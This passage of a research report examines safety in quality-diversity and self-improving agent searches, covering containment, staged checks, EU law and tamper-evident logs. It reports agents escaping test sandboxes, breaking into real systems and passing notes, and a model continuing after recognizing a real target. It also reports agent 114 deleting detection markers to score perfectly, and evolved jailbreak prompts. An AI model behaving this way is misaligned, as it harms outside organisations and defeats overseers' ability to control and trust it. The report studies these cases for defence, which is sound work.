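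The same method was less reliable on a real robot. In *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*, Smith, Lim and colleagues (2023) trained a four-legged robot with each version of the method four times. Each run lasted up to two hours and ended early if the robot left a circle with a radius of 75 centimeters. The two versions that could not walk back to safety lasted about 100 evaluations on average, and the one with a predictor lasted only slightly longer than plain MAP-Elites. The versions that could walk back averaged 600 evaluations with the predictor and 1,400 without it, and their archives were equally full. Most of the safety therefore came from correcting mistakes, which does not help if the first mistake is catastrophic.

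Lim and colleagues also measured how much their networks' predictions for a candidate disagreed. High disagreement means that the networks were trained on few similar movements, so running the candidate would improve them the most, but their safety prediction is also least reliable. A search for novelty will keep running into this conflict because it favors candidates unlike those its predictor was trained on.

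### Ways to handle unsafe candidates

Engineers and game designers have long had methods for handling "infeasible" candidates, which break a rule, such as a machine part that costs too much or a puzzle with no solution. These methods could also apply to unsafe candidates, but the studies below did not test that use. The table shows how six options would apply to controller D.

| Method | What happens to controller D | Main cost |
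|---|---|---|
| Reject on sight | It runs, and the search discards it when a check finds it dangerous | D can have no descendants |
| Penalize the score | It runs, loses points and enters its empty cell anyway | The penalty has no effect without competition |
| Block the cell | It runs, and the search discards it along with every other fast, low flyer | Safe members of the cell are lost too |
| Require a minimum of safety | It runs, and the search stores it only if it passes a safety test | Few candidates may pass |
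| Keep a separate population | It runs, joins the unsafe controllers and can still have children | The lab stores and breeds unsafe members |
| Stay near known safe behavior | It never runs, if the search correctly predicts how it will fly | The search finds less that is new |

A penalty usually has the form f(x) − λv(x), where v(x) measures how badly a candidate breaks the rule. If λ is too small, a harmful candidate with a high score still wins, and if it is very large, the penalty works much like rejection. *Adaptive Penalty Methods for Genetic Optimization of Constrained Combinatorial Problems* describes a penalty that adapts to feedback from the search. In MAP-Elites, though, a penalty of any size matters only when two candidates compete. After a 10-point penalty, D would score −8 and still become the elite of its empty cell.

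A minimum criterion closes this gap by requiring a candidate to pass a test before it can reproduce. One variant of novelty search works this way. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius point out in *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search* that in a large search space with several constraints, it is hard to find a large, diverse set of candidates that pass.

Other methods keep infeasible solutions and try to repair them. *On a Feasible-Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) genetic algorithm for constrained optimization* (Kimbrough, Koehler and colleagues, 2008) studies a search that breeds one population of feasible solutions for better scores and another of infeasible solutions for smaller constraint violations. A child can belong to a different population from its parents, so a lineage can cross an infeasible region and reach feasible solutions on the other side.

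Khalifa, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Talakat*, combined this idea with MAP-Elites to design levels for games in which the player dodges huge numbers of bullets. Plain MAP-Elites had given poor results because some levels created millions of bullet sources in a fraction of a second and slowed the search. The researchers therefore gave every cell a feasible and an infeasible population. A feasible level had to stay under a limit on bullet sources and show at least ten bullets for more than half of its running time. When a cell was too full, the search removed the worst infeasible levels first. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes a related method, FI-MAP-Elites, which keeps feasible and infeasible solutions in separate archives. It alternates between the archives when choosing parents and scores infeasible solutions by how close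 they are to being feasible.

Keeping harmful candidates and selecting those closest to passing the safety check is the option most likely to preserve stepping stones, but it is also the most dangerous. A harmful program can do damage when it runs, whereas a game level that breaks a rule just wastes computing time. This selection also produces candidates that narrowly fail the check. Some of their descendants will pass because they are safe, but others will pass because the check is imperfect.

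*Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems* (2019) goes further and uses the size of the constraint violation as the descriptor. The archive then shows how much performance can be gained at each degree of violation. If the constraint were about harm, the search would look for the best solution at every level of harm, which would be useful to a red team but a bad idea for almost anyone else.

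The last option in the table is a proposal by Sheth and colleagues, who borrow it from research on safe exploration. A search would accept only candidates within a fixed distance of known safe behavior. This method needs a good measure of distance, because two programs that differ by one character can behave very differently. It also needs a rule for updating the set of safe behaviors. If every approved candidate joins the set, the search can reach behavior through many small steps that it would have rejected as a single step. If the set never grows, the search eventually stops finding anything new.

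### A blocked cell on the drone grid

Blocking a cell excludes its members and can also keep the search from reaching other cells. Suppose the company closes the cell for fast, low flight, where D belongs. The company most wants a controller that flies fast at middle altitude, because E already delivers 25 parcels there at medium speed. Suppose also that speeding up E directly does not work, so the search can reach the wanted cell only from a controller that already flies fast.

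Without the block, C produces D, and D produces G, which flies as fast as D but higher and delivers 40 parcels. D is dangerous and nearly useless, but it is a parent of the best controller in the grid. With the block, the search discards D before it can have children, so it cannot reach G by this route.

The search may still be able to reach G by another route. E could have a child that flies at medium speed and high altitude, that child could have one that flies fast at high altitude, and that one could have a child that flies fast at middle altitude. This route takes three successful mutations instead of two. If each takes about 100 tries, the block adds about 100 evaluations, and the company still gets G. But if the battery cannot support fast flight at high altitude, this route does not exist, and the company loses G. The company cannot tell from the archive alone whether the battery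 can support it.

The company could also keep D in a separate population, where it could be a parent inside the simulator but never fly a real drone. That preserves the short route, provided the simulator is isolated and nobody mistakes D for a finished product.

### How much do odd members matter?

The drone example depends on the assumption that a poor member can have a valuable descendant, which several experiments support. Mouret and Clune cite one of them, the image experiment that Ecoffet and colleagues wanted to build on. In it, MAP-Elites found better images for each kind of object than separate searches did, possibly because an image evolved for one niche was often a good starting point for another.

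The most detailed evidence comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, a system that improves coding agents by having them rewrite their own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one agent, which consisted of a language model and two simple tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The language model itself never changed. Each iteration had four steps:

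1. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working children are more likely to be chosen, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts more. It enters the archive if it runs and can edit code, however low its score.

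The requirement in the last step is a minimum criterion for function, not safety. About half of all children (51.3 percent) met it.

Over 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. Two of the best agent's ancestors, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but their descendants went on to beat every earlier agent. A rule that discarded any agent scoring below its parent would have ended this lineage at iteration 4.

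Zhang and colleagues also tested reduced versions on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always breeds from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The gap between 50.0 and 23.0 percent overstates the value of odd members, because the version without an archive also lost the ability to return to its good agents. The version that always bred from the best agent kept that ability, so the 10-point gap between it and the full DGM is a better estimate of what weaker parents contribute. That estimate is still rough, because Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard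 deviation of 2.3.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) later raised doubts about gains of this kind. It cites an evaluation in which evolving the software around a model could fail to beat using more computing power on each task, and could overfit badly to its tests. Overfitting cannot explain all of the DGM's gains, since the best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2 percent for the original agent. But one of the DGM's improvements was to make several attempts and let a language model pick the best, which also uses more computing power on each task.

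That improvement closely resembles the winning AFlow workflow, which refused far fewer requests for harmful code than its simpler predecessor. A safety filter based on refusals might therefore have removed one of the DGM's best ideas. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behavior in their agents, which they ran in a sandbox, but they scored the agents on programming tasks and not on refusals.

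Rainbow Teaming provides similar evidence for prompts. Two reduced versions of the method, one without stepping stones and one that never moved prompts between cells, did worse than the full method.

Neither experiment removed only the harmful members. The reduced versions of the DGM ignored agents because they were old or weak, and those of Rainbow Teaming excluded harmless and harmful prompts alike. The results show that stepping stones matter, but they do not measure how much value the search would lose with a safety filter.

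Researchers could measure how much a filter hurts the search by comparing three runs with the same budget: one without a filter, one that removes every member a judge considers harmful, and one that removes the same number at random. The gap between the first two, measured only on the safe niches, would be the loss caused by the filter. The gap between the last two would show whether harmful members are more useful as parents than other members. If they are not, a lab could make up for the filter by running the search a little longer.

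### Searching with a placeholder

Red teams can sometimes remove the harmful content from the search entirely. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) used MAP-Elites to evolve only the structure of an attack. Each attack combined a persuasion strategy, an optional second strategy, a text encoding, and a persona. All of them contained the same placeholder, a generic request for help with something harmful, in place of a specific request.

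The grid had 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six length ranges, and the search filled 36 of them. Scores ran from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance, with 0.4 for an ambiguous answer. The best attacks scored 0.8 on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 0.4 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Devstral-small-2, a coding model without dedicated safety training, they scored 1.0.

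The most important open question is whether the same structure would work with a real request instead of a placeholder. A model may answer a vague request with harmless generalities and still refuse a specific one. The judge adds uncertainty because it checked only for typical refusal phrases. Mitra reviewed 50 responses by hand and estimated that the judge misclassified about 12 percent. The judge also does not distinguish seriously harmful answers from trivial ones, so a high score shows little more than that the model did not refuse.

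A placeholder spares the red team from writing, storing and reading dangerous requests and answers during the search. It does not make the archive harmless, since anyone who has the archive can replace the generic request with a real one. A search for malicious programs could do something similar by having them alter a dummy file. This does not work for toxic molecules, because the structure itself is the harmful part.

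### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues think some loss is unavoidable. They describe a trilemma between speed (how fast a system produces new things), novelty (how original they are) and safety, in which improving any two "necessarily degrades the third." They offer no proof but give the example of the OpenClaw agent, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of launch, while its public registry grew to over 5,400 add-on skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry.

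These numbers show that a collection of skills grew quickly and had security flaws, but not that slower growth would have led to fewer flaws per skill or that better checks would have made the skills less original.

The walking robot is a counterexample to the strong version of the claim. Lim and colleagues' method was far safer than ordinary quality-diversity search and filled more of the archive with the same number of evaluations, so it improved on safety, diversity and speed, at least if speed is measured in evaluations. But each evaluation took longer. On the physical robot, the version with a predictor completed 600 evaluations in two hours and the version without one completed 1,400, although both filled their archives equally well.

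A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. Once no change to a search can improve safety, speed or novelty without worsening another of the three, any further gain in safety must reduce speed or novelty. But this is true of any conflicting goals, and a lab cannot use it to determine whether its own search has reached that point. Ecoffet and colleagues were more cautious in 2020 and wrote that the evidence did not settle whether creativity and control could be reconciled.

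Sheth and colleagues also discuss the worry that constraints on open-ended systems may not work or may destroy what makes the systems useful. They want early safety analysis rather than broad limits on development, and they think designers should openly choose the balance between exploration and safety guarantees for each application. They would accept more exploration with weaker guarantees in art and games, and a slower, more conservative search in drug discovery.

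## Where should candidates run before anyone knows whether they are harmful?

No filter catches every harmful candidate, so some will run. They can first do damage during evaluation, before the archive has stored anything, so safeguards on the archive alone come too late to prevent it.

The risk of running a candidate depends on what the candidate is. When a red team tests a prompt on a model that can only write text, the worst result is harmful text in a log. If the model can also send email or run commands, an evolved prompt can trigger real actions, so the red team should treat the test like running an unknown program. Candidates that are themselves programs or agents can do damage on their first run, because they have whatever access the machine allows.

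Physical designs leave more time for checks because they can be simulated before anyone builds them. The drone company can crash controller D in a simulator a thousand times without hurting anyone, and a drug search can score a molecule by its predicted effects without making it. But a simulator or a toxicity model may be wrong about the odd designs that this kind of search favors. Laboratory synthesis gives a real measurement, but it exposes people to the molecule, and nobody can undo the exposure. A cautious lab would simulate everything and make only the few candidates that a chemist has approved. If software orders the synthesis by itself, somebody has to add that approval step to the software.

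### Agents that left their test environments in 2026

The best evidence on containment comes from two AI companies whose agents escaped during cybersecurity tests. These tests were not quality-diversity searches, but they similarly involved a very large number of automated runs, a score to maximize, and candidates whose abilities nobody fully knew.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers the more serious case. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got out through an internal service that supplied software packages and used it to leave each other notes. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find answers to their test. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it applies for customers in order to measure what the models could do.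 Its monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, did not cover these tests.

OpenAI had early warnings. One of its teams noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, an alarm led responders to the test, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. The company took the package service offline on July 5 and resumed testing on July 7. Agents reached the internet again the next day and Hugging Face's internal systems on July 11. OpenAI began stopping the runs on July 19.

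That disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations in six of those runs. The models did not have to escape a sandbox, because a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left the internet connection open. They had been told in the prompt that they had no internet access, so they mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued anyway. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

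Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, an AlphaEvolve experiment with 100,000 programs would have about four such runs. The rate doesn't apply directly to AlphaEvolve, because these tests told the model to break into something, but rare failures have many chances to occur in a long search.

There have been other incidents. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case in which OpenAI paused a pre-release model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

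### What each layer stops

Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Most of the layers below come from ordinary computer security and can be applied to archives with little change.

| Layer | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine or container | Damage to the computer that runs the search | Flaws in the isolation itself |
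| No network, or a short list of permitted connections | Attacks on outsiders and copying data out | Any permitted service can become a way out |
| No real passwords or keys | Use of real accounts, data and money | Passwords that a candidate finds elsewhere |
| Time and resource limits | Endless loops and very long attempts | Quick damage, and work spread over many candidates |
| An evaluator out of the candidate's reach | Candidates that edit their own scores | Candidates that exploit a badly designed score |
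| A run-wide stop | Copies and descendants that carry on after one is caught | Alarms that people ignore |

OpenAI's incident shows that the second layer needs as much care as the first, because the services a sandbox can reach can give a candidate a way out. OpenAI now requires virtual machines, each with its own operating system, for high-risk code. It also blocks network traffic at two independent points, in the sandbox and in the wider computing cluster, and is isolating or replacing the supporting services. Anthropic asks outside testers to allow only one connection, to the model itself, and to keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox, so that a candidate can use the model without having access to the keys. Before every evaluation, testers should check this setup and have the model try to break out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

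A time limit on each candidate does not limit what a series of candidates can do together, which matters especially for archives. The agents that drove the OpenAI incident used very large amounts of reasoning, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked, which is a good argument for cutting attempts short. But shared notes let one agent continue where another had stopped, so a limit on each agent would not have limited the group. An evolutionary search has the same weakness by design, because a child inherits its parent's code. Wiping the sandbox between candidates removes stray notes but not what a lineage carries in its own files.

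Impossible tasks make long attempts worse. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes came from those 198. Anthropic therefore wants testers to confirm that every task is solvable. A quality-diversity search often cannot meet that condition, since some of its cells may be impossible to fill. Impossible cells are harmless when mutation is random, but they could matter when the search assigns a capable agent a particular empty cell to fill and rewards it only for succeeding.

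The evaluator needs protection because rewarding cheating can lead to other kinds of misbehavior. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to break out of its sandbox and tamper with its own reward, while the version from before this training did not misbehave to the same degree. Although the experiment used training rather than evolution, a search that stores a successful cheat as an elite and breeds from it also rewards cheating, so it may produce candidates that attack the sandbox too.

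Being able to stop a run helps only if someone does so when needed. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In August, it was still building the tools to halt every test of a given kind at once. Anthropic has automated more of the decision with a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

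Both companies also found that wording matters. Anthropic now wants prompts to forbid internet access instead of claiming that there is none. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software made its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. But a search that evolves agents should not depend on this effect, because the search may rewrite the agents' instructions.

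### What archive-based systems report

Zhang and colleagues describe safeguards at several of these layers for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents. Every agent ran and rewrote itself inside a sandbox, under strict time and resource limits, with limited network access and no way to change the host computer. Its task was limited to improving at coding tests by editing its own Python code. The agents could not alter the rules for maintaining the archive or choosing parents. The team monitored performance and code changes, kept the full lineage so it could return to an earlier version, and did not use the agents for real software work.

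The agents needed at least one outside connection to reach the commercial language models they depended on, but the safety discussion does not list which connections the team allowed. The ethics statement restricts self-improvement to the agent's own code "and evaluation harnesses", the software that runs the tests. Read literally, this would let an agent change the software that scores it, though the wording may just be loose. As a future safeguard, Zhang and colleagues suggest a part of the system that agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

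The slow pace also made oversight easier. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks to produce 80 new agents, or roughly six a day, which a small team can follow. A service that produces tens of thousands of programs per experiment would need automatic monitoring.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same framework. It raised the score of agents based on the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8 to 93.3 percent on Polyglot without changing the model. Liu, Liu and colleagues' description of the method covers how the search chooses parents, tasks and types of change, but not where the agents run or what they can reach. They may well use the same kind of sandbox, but a group working only from that description would have to design the containment itself.

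When two lineages have attempted the same task, the new method also lets an agent from one study the log of the other's attempt and adapt what worked. This sharing is intentional, unlike the sharing of notes in OpenAI's incident, and it makes the search more efficient. But it could also spread a bad habit, or an instruction hidden in a log, from one lineage to another. Some of OpenAI's agents dropped their objections after another agent told them to go ahead, so a cautious lab would screen logs before other candidates read them.

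A text-only search needs less containment if it uses a placeholder for the harmful request, as Mitra's did.

### Checks between stages

Running candidates in a sandbox limits the damage a bad one can do, and evaluating them in stages limits how long it runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine first tested each new agent on 10 SWE-bench tasks. Agents that could still edit code were tested on 50 more. Those that solved over 40 percent of the 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive were tested on another 140.

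Zhang and colleagues tested agents in stages to save money and to measure the best agents more accurately, but stages also reduce exposure to dangerous behavior. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in 1 percent of tasks, independently. The chance of at least one dangerous act is about 10 percent over 10 tasks, 45 percent over 60 and 87 percent over 200. A clean first stage of 10 tasks is therefore weak evidence of safety, since this agent would get through it about nine times out of ten.

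A lab could place a cheap safety check before each stage. The following sequence is a proposal, not a practice that any of these groups reports:

1. Before the first 10 tasks, a program scans the code change for new network calls, access to files outside the agent's folder and edits to the tests.
2. During those tasks, the sandbox contains fake passwords that no honest solution needs. If the agent touches one or tries a blocked connection, the search stops it and sets it aside.
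3. Before the agent can enter the archive, the lab sends it a small set of harmful requests and counts the refusals.
4. Before the last 140 tasks, a person reads the code change and the logs. Few agents get this far, so the work stays manageable.

The fake passwords resemble the "deception-based tripwires" that OpenAI is already adding to its research systems. The third check has to happen before an agent enters the archive, because weak agents may skip the later stages. On Polyglot, an agent that could edit code but solved four or fewer of its first 10 tasks got no further testing, yet it still entered the archive and could become a parent.

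A short refusal test can catch a large change, such as the fall in refusal rate from 99.4 to 54.4 percent in Shao and colleagues' coding agent. Suppose a lab sends each agent 20 requests and sets aside any agent that refuses fewer than 19. If the answers are independent, the original agent would fail less than 1 percent of the time, and the changed one would almost never pass. Small changes are harder to catch. An agent that refused 95 percent of requests would pass about three times in four.

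Any fixed check also pushes the search toward harmful agents that it fails to catch, because those agents survive. Anthropic saw a similar risk in training and modified its escape classifier there so that models would not learn to evade it. A lab that keeps an archive of agents could at least exclude safety-check results from the fitness score and from the logs that parent agents read when planning their next change.

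### Does the EU's AI Act cover such tests?

The 2026 incidents also raised the question of whether the law requires any of this. On July 31, European Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Two days later, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of both companies. They had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and requested more information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to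 January. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. The Commission says it has only sent requests and is still assessing the replies.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the incidents fall outside the law because they happened during tests. However, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent operates in the real world. His reading fits the purpose of the law, though a rule about real-world testing applies more naturally to a planned trial than to an accident.

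The Commission, however, told MLex that a company's internal use of a model, including tests like these, might count as placing the model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He thinks the Act needs an update if the exemption does cover escaped models.

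Pistillo (2025) sets a different boundary in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo written at the safety organization Apollo Research before the incidents. He argues that the Act arguably covers a model once a company uses it internally, unless the company developed and uses it solely for scientific research, but arguably does not cover earlier research and testing. He also points out that developers of covered models with systemic risk must manage those risks throughout the model's life, including development. That duty could apply to safety tests of a model that a company plans to sell. It is a weaker basis for action over the model that caused most of the damage in OpenAI's case, a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

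Under Pistillo's interpretation, an evolved agent that has only run in a sandbox would probably be exempt, but it would probably lose the exemption once the company used it to write its own software. A university group has a better claim to the exception for pure science but should not take it for granted. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the exceptions for scientific research fit current AI research poorly.

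## What should be logged so that a harmful member can be traced?

The default version of MAP-Elites keeps no history. When a child outscores the elite in its cell, the search discards the old elite, and at the end Mouret and Clune's procedure returns only the current solutions and their scores. If a harmful controller has a child and then loses its cell to a higher-scoring controller, the child may have the same fault, but the final grid would not show where the fault came from or which other members share it. Mouret and Clune must have kept extra records, because they traced the ancestry of four elites, but an engineer who follows only the published steps will not have those records.

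The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the lineage of every agent in its archive, but Zhang and colleagues discard agents that fail to run or can no longer edit code. A discarded agent could have done something dangerous in the sandbox before the search rejected it. A lab therefore needs a log, separate from the archive, of every candidate, including the rejected ones.

### One record for each candidate

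No published standard appears to cover logging for search archives. ISO/IEC's general standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, reached its final draft in 2026 and concerns events in AI systems of all kinds. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. But the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*.

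*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), written with products such as bank chatbots in mind, provides the most useful model. It recommends recording approvals and waivers in the same log as the technical data, because investigators otherwise have to reconstruct events from experiment trackers, configuration files and emails. The proposed record below applies this idea to evolved candidates, using the example of D, the drone controller that flies fast just above the street.

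| Field | Entry for controller D | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and content hash | D, with a fingerprint of its exact code | Whether a file found elsewhere is this controller |
| Parents | C | Where a harmful part may have come from |
| Mutation | Random changes to two settings | What is new in this controller |
| Model and evaluator versions | No language model; simulator version 2.3 | Which members to retest if a component proves faulty |
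| Random seed | 70314 | How to repeat the same mutation |
| Descriptor | Fast, low | Why the search put it in this cell |
| Fitness | 2 parcels | How it compared with its rivals |
| Raw judge output | The full simulated flight path | Whether the score was right |
| Safety flags | Passed within a meter of a balcony | Which checks it failed |
| Disposition and reviewer | Kept on day 1; quarantined on day 9 by a named person, with the reason | Who decided what, and why |

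The disposition is the decision about what to do with a member. Under quarantine, few people can open the member and the search can no longer use it as a parent. The content hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes.

The "parents" field should include everything that influenced the change. AlphaEvolve, for example, shows its language model other programs as inspiration, and a harmful idea could come from one of those. The raw judge output matters because judges make mistakes. If the lab kept only a score of 0.5, it would have to run the candidate again to apply a better judge.

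The logged evaluator version should identify the test tasks as well as the software. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) found that a poisoned benchmark can contaminate later generations of self-modifying agents, and that the contamination often persists even after further evolution on clean tests. A lab that learns of a bad test set can use the evaluator version to find every member that those tests helped to select.

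### Tracing the descendants of a flagged controller

Suppose a reviewer flags controller D on day 9, after it has had children. According to the log, the mutation that produced D raised the drone's target speed and cut its minimum obstacle distance from 3 meters to zero. The second change is the harmful one. The table lists D and seven other controllers from the same run.

| Controller | Parents | Obstacle distance | Parcels | In the final grid? |
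|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | C | 0 m | 2 | Yes |
| E | B | 3 m | 25 | No, L replaced it |
| G | D | 0 m | 40 | No, I replaced it |
| H | D | 0 m | 20 | No, J replaced it |
| I | G | 4 m | 43 | Yes |
| J | H | 0 m | 23 | Yes |
| K | I | 4 m | 30 | Yes |
| L | E and G | 3 m | 28 | Yes |

To find D's descendants, the reviewer starts with a set containing only D, adds every controller that has a parent in the set, and repeats this until nothing new turns up. If P(x) stands for the parents of x, the rule is

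$$S_0 = \{D\}, \qquad S_{k+1} = S_k \cup \{x : P(x) \cap S_k \neq \emptyset\}$$

The first round adds G and H, the second adds I, J and L, and the third adds K. A fourth round adds nothing, so D has six descendants. E is a parent of L but not a descendant of D.

The reviewer looks up the obstacle distance of each descendant. G, H and J inherited the distance of zero. A mutation raised it to 4 meters in I, K inherited the safer value from I, and L got its distance from E instead of G. J is therefore the only faulty descendant still in the grid. If the company had deleted all of D's descendants, it would have lost I, its best controller, along with K and L. The reviewer should still find out what happened to G, because it was the best controller for a while and somebody may have copied it to a test drone.

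The final grid alone would not have been enough, even if it listed every member's parents. H is the parent of J, and G is a parent of I and L. The search discarded G and H, so nothing left in the grid would connect I, J, K or L to D.

Real cases will often be harder than this one, where the harmful part is a single number. If the controllers were neural networks, the fault could lie in thousands of connection strengths, and the reviewer would have to run the same obstacle test on every descendant. Descendants with a safe obstacle distance also need testing, since they may have other faults. The reviewer should also check controllers outside the lineage, because a different mutation could have produced the same zero independently, and check the ancestors to find where the fault began. C kept 3 meters, so the fault began with D, but if C had also had the zero, the search for descendants should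 have started further back.

*Phylotrack* (Dolson, Rodriguez-Papa and Moreno, 2024) describes a software library from digital evolution research that can track ancestry in any evolving population. At each birth, the search passes the parent's identifier to the library and receives one for the child. It also notifies the library when a member is removed. With a population of 100,000 very simple organisms, Phylotrack handled about 67,000 births per second and needed about 300 megabytes of memory. The family tree takes up very little space, though storing the full code of every candidate takes more.

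Two features of the 2024 version of Phylotrack could hinder a safety investigation. To save memory, it deletes lineages that have died out by default. It would keep G and H, which have living descendants, but erase a harmful controller that lost its cell before it had any children. A lab can and should turn this deletion off. Phylotrack also allows only one parent per child, so it could not record that L came from both E and G. Dolson and colleagues planned to add support for multiple parents.

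### Can a reviewer trust the log?

Tracing works only if nobody has altered the log. In an append-only log, software can add entries but cannot change or delete existing ones. When the reviewer quarantines D, the software leaves D's old "kept" entry in place and adds a new entry for the quarantine.

Hash chaining makes violations of this rule visible. Let r<sub>i</sub> be the entry at position i and H the function that computes hashes. The log then stores, with each entry,

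$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

so each hash depends on the entry and on the hash before it. If somebody edits entry 40 out of 100, its hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash causes a mismatch at entry 41, and so on to the end. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all of them, so the lab should regularly give the latest hash to someone outside the team. The method is well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that if an organization runs the log on its own systems, outsiders still have to trust that organization.

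An intact chain also does not show that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a hash-chained log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao gives a short proof that hashing cannot solve this problem, using two versions of the same run. In one, a program logs everything it does. In the other, it also does something forbidden and does not log it. The two logs are identical and both pass every check, so nobody who reads only the log can tell which version happened. Evidence of the forbidden action has to come from a record that the program does not write.

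Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with harnesses, the software that runs an AI agent's tools. In all 16 agent frameworks they examined, only the harness wrote the log. When they made one harness omit or invent messages in 28 runs, its own hash chain still verified every time. They then had the sandbox keep a second log of what passed between the harness and the language model. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

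Careful reading was a poor substitute for the second record. In an earlier test without that record, the most reliable language model noticed about half of the alterations, and a panel of human readers noticed 37 percent. Logs can also have unintended gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left tool calls out of its logs in 19 of 28 runs because it did not record the replies it rejected.

For a search archive, comparing the number of candidates run with the number of records logged would help reveal missing records. If the sandbox started 10,000 candidates and the log contains 9,998 records, someone needs to account for the other two.

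### How agent 114 got a perfect score

An outside record matters most when candidates can rewrite their own logging code. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, meant to stop agents from making up tool use. In very long conversations, the agents' language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote a command and a made-up result as ordinary text without running anything. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any.

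To detect invented tool use, the researchers had each agent's code insert special markers whenever a tool really ran. If the markers also appeared in text the model wrote, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks from SWE-bench. On each task, it could earn up to one point for avoiding invented tool use and, once it had managed that, up to one more for using a tool in every call to the model. Its final score, out of 2, was the average across the three tasks.

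The search ran for 150 iterations. Agent 96 made real progress and scored 1.67, or five of the six possible points. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool calls so that invented calls were easier to spot, then tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool use from the model's text.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the original problem. It had removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find.

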